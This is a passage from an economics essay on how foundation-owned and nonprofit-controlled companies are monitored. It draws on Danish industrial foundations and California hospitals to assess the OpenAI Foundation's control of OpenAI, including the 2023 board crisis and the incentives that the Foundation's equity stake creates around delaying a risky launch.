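The figures for 40 years are misleading because a founder typically creates the foundation when the company is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The last row deals with this by starting at age 30, and the difference is still large. But founders may have chosen foundations for companies that were already stable, so foundation ownership may not have caused the long lives. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues later disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations had helped pay for the research. The results may still be right, but the donors had an obvious interest in them.

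Departures of senior managers are better evidence of monitoring. Thomsen and his co-authors found that in a normal year, about 3 fewer managers per 100 companies left foundation-owned companies than left similar family firms. After a year of losses, about 7 more left. Families may find it hard to dismiss a relative, a problem that a foundation's directors may not have. The records don't show who resigned and who was dismissed, and the reaction to losses was no clearer than at other large companies. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from directors who leave managers alone in good years and act when the company does badly.

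### What keeps the directors attentive?

Fama argued that concern for their careers disciplines managers, but Hansmann and Thomsen doubted that it disciplines these directors. The average director of a Danish industrial foundation was 64, nearly ten years older than the average director of an investor-owned company, and probably wasn't hoping for a better job. The pay wasn't much of an incentive either. It averaged a little over $13,000 a year, and a tenth of the directors received nothing. Hansmann and Thomsen also found very few known cases of directors steering the company's business to their own firms, though such deals are hard to detect.

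Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that the directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs. Someone who takes over a famous company with instructions to preserve it may feel responsible for it without owning any of it. They thought people were more likely to feel this way if their position resembled an owner's and kept them at some distance from the managers.

To test this, they scored 110 foundation-owned companies from 0 to 5. A company got one point for each condition it met: no more than two members of its board sat on the foundation's board, outsiders held some of its shares, the foundation had its own office, the foundation owned another company, and the foundation had a general charitable purpose. From 2003 to 2008, the companies earned an average of 5 per cent a year on their assets. Each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, after allowing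 for size, age, industry and year.

Separation between the boards seemed to matter. Companies earned 6.4 per cent if at most two of their directors sat on the foundation's board and 3.8 per cent if more did. Returns were highest when there was some overlap but no more than a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. One or two shared directors can keep the foundation informed, but if everyone sits on both boards, the directors have to judge their own work.

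A profitable company can more easily afford extra directors and a separate office, so success may have caused some of the separation. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company with itself over time, the relationship between separation and profit was no longer clear, but the companies' structures had hardly changed in those years, so there was little to compare. They also found that companies' scores in 1998 predicted their profits after 2003, which is harder to explain by success coming first. The 1.1 points are not a reliable estimate of a reform's effect, but it is still plausible that people monitor badly when they monitor themselves.

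Denmark's foundation-owned banks suggest that nonprofit owners can monitor badly. The banks were savings associations that converted to this form under a 1988 law, so their foundations had no admired founder to live up to. The law also required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only 6 survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and people partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. Those directors had no personal share of the profit, but that evidently didn't make them cautious with other people's money. In 2011 the Danish parliament dropped the rule about overlapping boards.

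### Hospitals that followed the money

All these studies judge nonprofits by how well their companies did. A charity is also supposed to care about something besides money. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) tested whether that affected how nonprofit hospitals behaved.

In 1990 California began paying hospitals extra for treating the poor. A hospital qualified if at least 25 per cent of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for the poor. It then received an extra 240 to 1,052 dollars for each day it treated a Medicaid patient, but nothing extra for treating an uninsured one. The average hospital just below the threshold could gain about 3 million dollars a year by crossing it, so these hospitals had a strong reason to attract more Medicaid patients.

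Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals reacted in much the same way, taking profitable Medicaid patients from public hospitals and leaving those hospitals with more of the uninsured. Public hospitals barely reacted, because local governments cut their subsidies by about 100 dollars for every extra 100 dollars they received.

The private hospitals then saved the money. For every $100 of the new payments, net worth rose by about $85 at nonprofits and $100 at for-profits, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the money went into financial assets, and neither kind of hospital noticeably increased its spending on care or equipment. Infant deaths did not fall faster in places where more Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals.

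This counts against the idea that nonprofits ignore financial incentives because nobody can pocket the surplus, since somebody at these hospitals was watching the money closely. It also suggests that a nonprofit may not use a windfall for its mission unless someone makes it, though the hospitals may have been saving for later care. Hospitals depend on donations much less than most charities do, but so does an AI company's nonprofit owner, so the comparison is good in that respect.

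### OpenAI's directors lose to its staff

In November 2023 OpenAI was still a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit's board. Investors and employees held claims on the profit but couldn't vote the directors out. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders without equity in the company. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

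Unlike the three outsiders, OpenAI's employees and investors had money at stake. Employees were preparing to sell some of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars, and the sale might collapse if Altman stayed away. Investors pressed for his return. Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars and had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

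The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and having no equity probably made it easier for them to use it, since someone about to lose a lot of money might have hesitated. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which a residual claimant would be very unlikely to say.

But the directors couldn't make anyone stay. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, any member can leave a team, and the monitor has power because he can remove one member while the rest carry on. Here almost the whole team threatened to leave together, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Staff who can refuse to cooperate are a valuable check on a leader who wants to misuse a company, but in this case they protected the leader from the directors who were supposed to check him.

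The planned share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to side with Altman. If an employee had shares worth 2 million dollars at the sale price, they were being asked to risk that money for reasons the directors wouldn't disclose. Money wasn't necessarily the main reason, though. Many employees trusted Altman, and the directors never gave them a detailed explanation.

The episode is also a poor test of how a nonprofit would handle a dangerous AI system. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors in practice lacked one of the owner's five rights, the ability to observe the team's work, long before they tried to use their power to dismiss.

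### What OpenAI's nonprofit has now

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's 26 per cent of the company was worth about 140.2 billion dollars at the end of 2025, and its rights to more shares were worth 26.8 billion. The Foundation gave away about 41 million dollars that year, or 25 cents per 1,000 dollars of these holdings. It had received the shares two months before the year ended, so this is weak evidence of how generous it will be. Taylor, who chairs the board, said the Foundation would begin with a 25-billion-dollar commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

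The Foundation's control of the company doesn't come from the 26 per cent. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger when the restructuring took effect, at 27 per cent. Control comes from a separate Class N share, which gives the Foundation almost complete power over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar, who belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, explain this in Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They point out that the company's articles don't define such decisions, and that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. (It has nothing in common with Anthropic's Class N except the name.)

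The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. California's attorney general told Fortune that his office had also secured concessions on the proper use of charitable assets and a commitment to stay in the state. According to Bracy and Aguilar, his approval depended on the Foundation continuing to operate as a genuine nonprofit. They reported in July 2026 that his office was still investigating OpenAI, which isn't a finding of wrongdoing but does mean that the company was still being monitored from outside.

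The boards may be the weakest part of the arrangement. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the OpenAI Foundation, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. That is an improvement, but on a board of eight it would still allow an overlap of 75 per cent. The Danish companies did best with an overlap of no more than 25 per cent. A director who has approved a product's launch date on the company's board may find it hard to object to that date on the Foundation's board.

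Elon Musk, an early donor, sued to remove Altman and reverse OpenAI's change to a for-profit business. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The dismissal left OpenAI's structure in place but did not settle whether its leaders had treated the charity fairly. It also suggests that donors are an unreliable substitute for an attorney general, since even one of the richest people in the world missed the deadline.

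On 8 June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. It said it hadn't decided on the timing and "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Investors valued it at 852 billion dollars at the time, although it was still losing money. The coalition that Bracy and Aguilar belong to asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share offerings, to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its structure. Bracy and Aguilar thought the regulator should delay the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI did so.

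### A reason to watch, or a reason to want a high price?

In OpenAI's view, the Foundation's stake ties the mission to the business. Taylor argued that the Foundation will have more to spend on good causes as the company succeeds. If so, the stake also gives the Foundation a reason to monitor the company well. If its shares had fallen 1 per cent in value at the end of 2025, it would have lost 1.4 billion dollars, more than thirty times what it gave away that year. The directors wouldn't lose any of their own money, but the Danish evidence suggests that people can look after a company well without a personal stake. The California hospitals also closely watched money that nobody could keep for themselves.

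The stake may also give a charity with a safety mission a reason to want a high share price. The company has no profits to pay as dividends, so the Foundation will probably have to sell shares to keep its promises. At the valuation of late 2025, it would have to sell nearly a fifth of its shares to raise 25 billion dollars. Any fall in the price means less money for medical research. The Foundation's rights to extra shares strengthen this incentive, because they pay off only if the price rises more than tenfold.

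Suppose the company is worth 852 billion dollars and the Foundation still owns 26 per cent, although new investment may have reduced that share. In billions of dollars, the Foundation's own gains and losses would be:

| | While it holds 26% | After selling, with the Class N share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers waste 10 | −2.6 | 0 |
| A safety delay costs the company 40 | −10.4 | 0 |

The same stake that makes waste expensive to the Foundation makes caution expensive too. If its directors were sure that the delay would prevent 100 billion dollars of harm to outsiders, they ought to order it in either case. But the danger from a new AI system is usually uncertain. If they thought there was only a 1 in 10 chance that the delay would prevent that harm, they would count it as worth 10 on average, slightly less than the 10.4 it would cost their charity. A Foundation that counted only its own money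 against the harm would then let the launch proceed, whereas one without shares would order the delay. (Counting every shareholder's loss, the delay would cost more than it was worth, so a controller without a stake can also be too cautious.)

Both readings can be right because they concern different failures. The stake probably makes the Foundation more alert to shirking by the company's managers, but nothing in the Danish or Californian evidence suggests that it would do the same for harm to outsiders.

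The Class N share would let the Foundation sell its 26 per cent stake and keep control of the company. That is a flaw if the main danger is a badly run company, because the Foundation would have no financial reason to use its control well. Founders who give away their shares but keep their votes raise the same worry. But the share is useful if the main danger is that the charity will put the share price before safety. The Foundation could sell its shares, invest the money elsewhere and then judge the company's models without losing anything by saying no. It would then resemble Anthropic's disinterested trust.

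Selling such a large stake would take years, however, and an owner that is selling has an especially strong reason to avoid bad news. The $26.8 billion in rights would still tie the Foundation to the share price unless it could dispose of those too. Whatever the Foundation earned, most of the people making its decisions would still be the people who run the company's board.

The Class N share also doesn't guarantee that anyone will obey the Foundation. It gives the Foundation much the same formal power the nonprofit's directors had in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman and had to take him back. After a listing, employees could sell their shares on any trading day and would see immediately how much a halted release had cost them. The Foundation would be in a stronger position than the old board if it could explain its reasons publicly and the attorneys general backed it, but in a weaker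 one if most of its own directors had already voted for the release.
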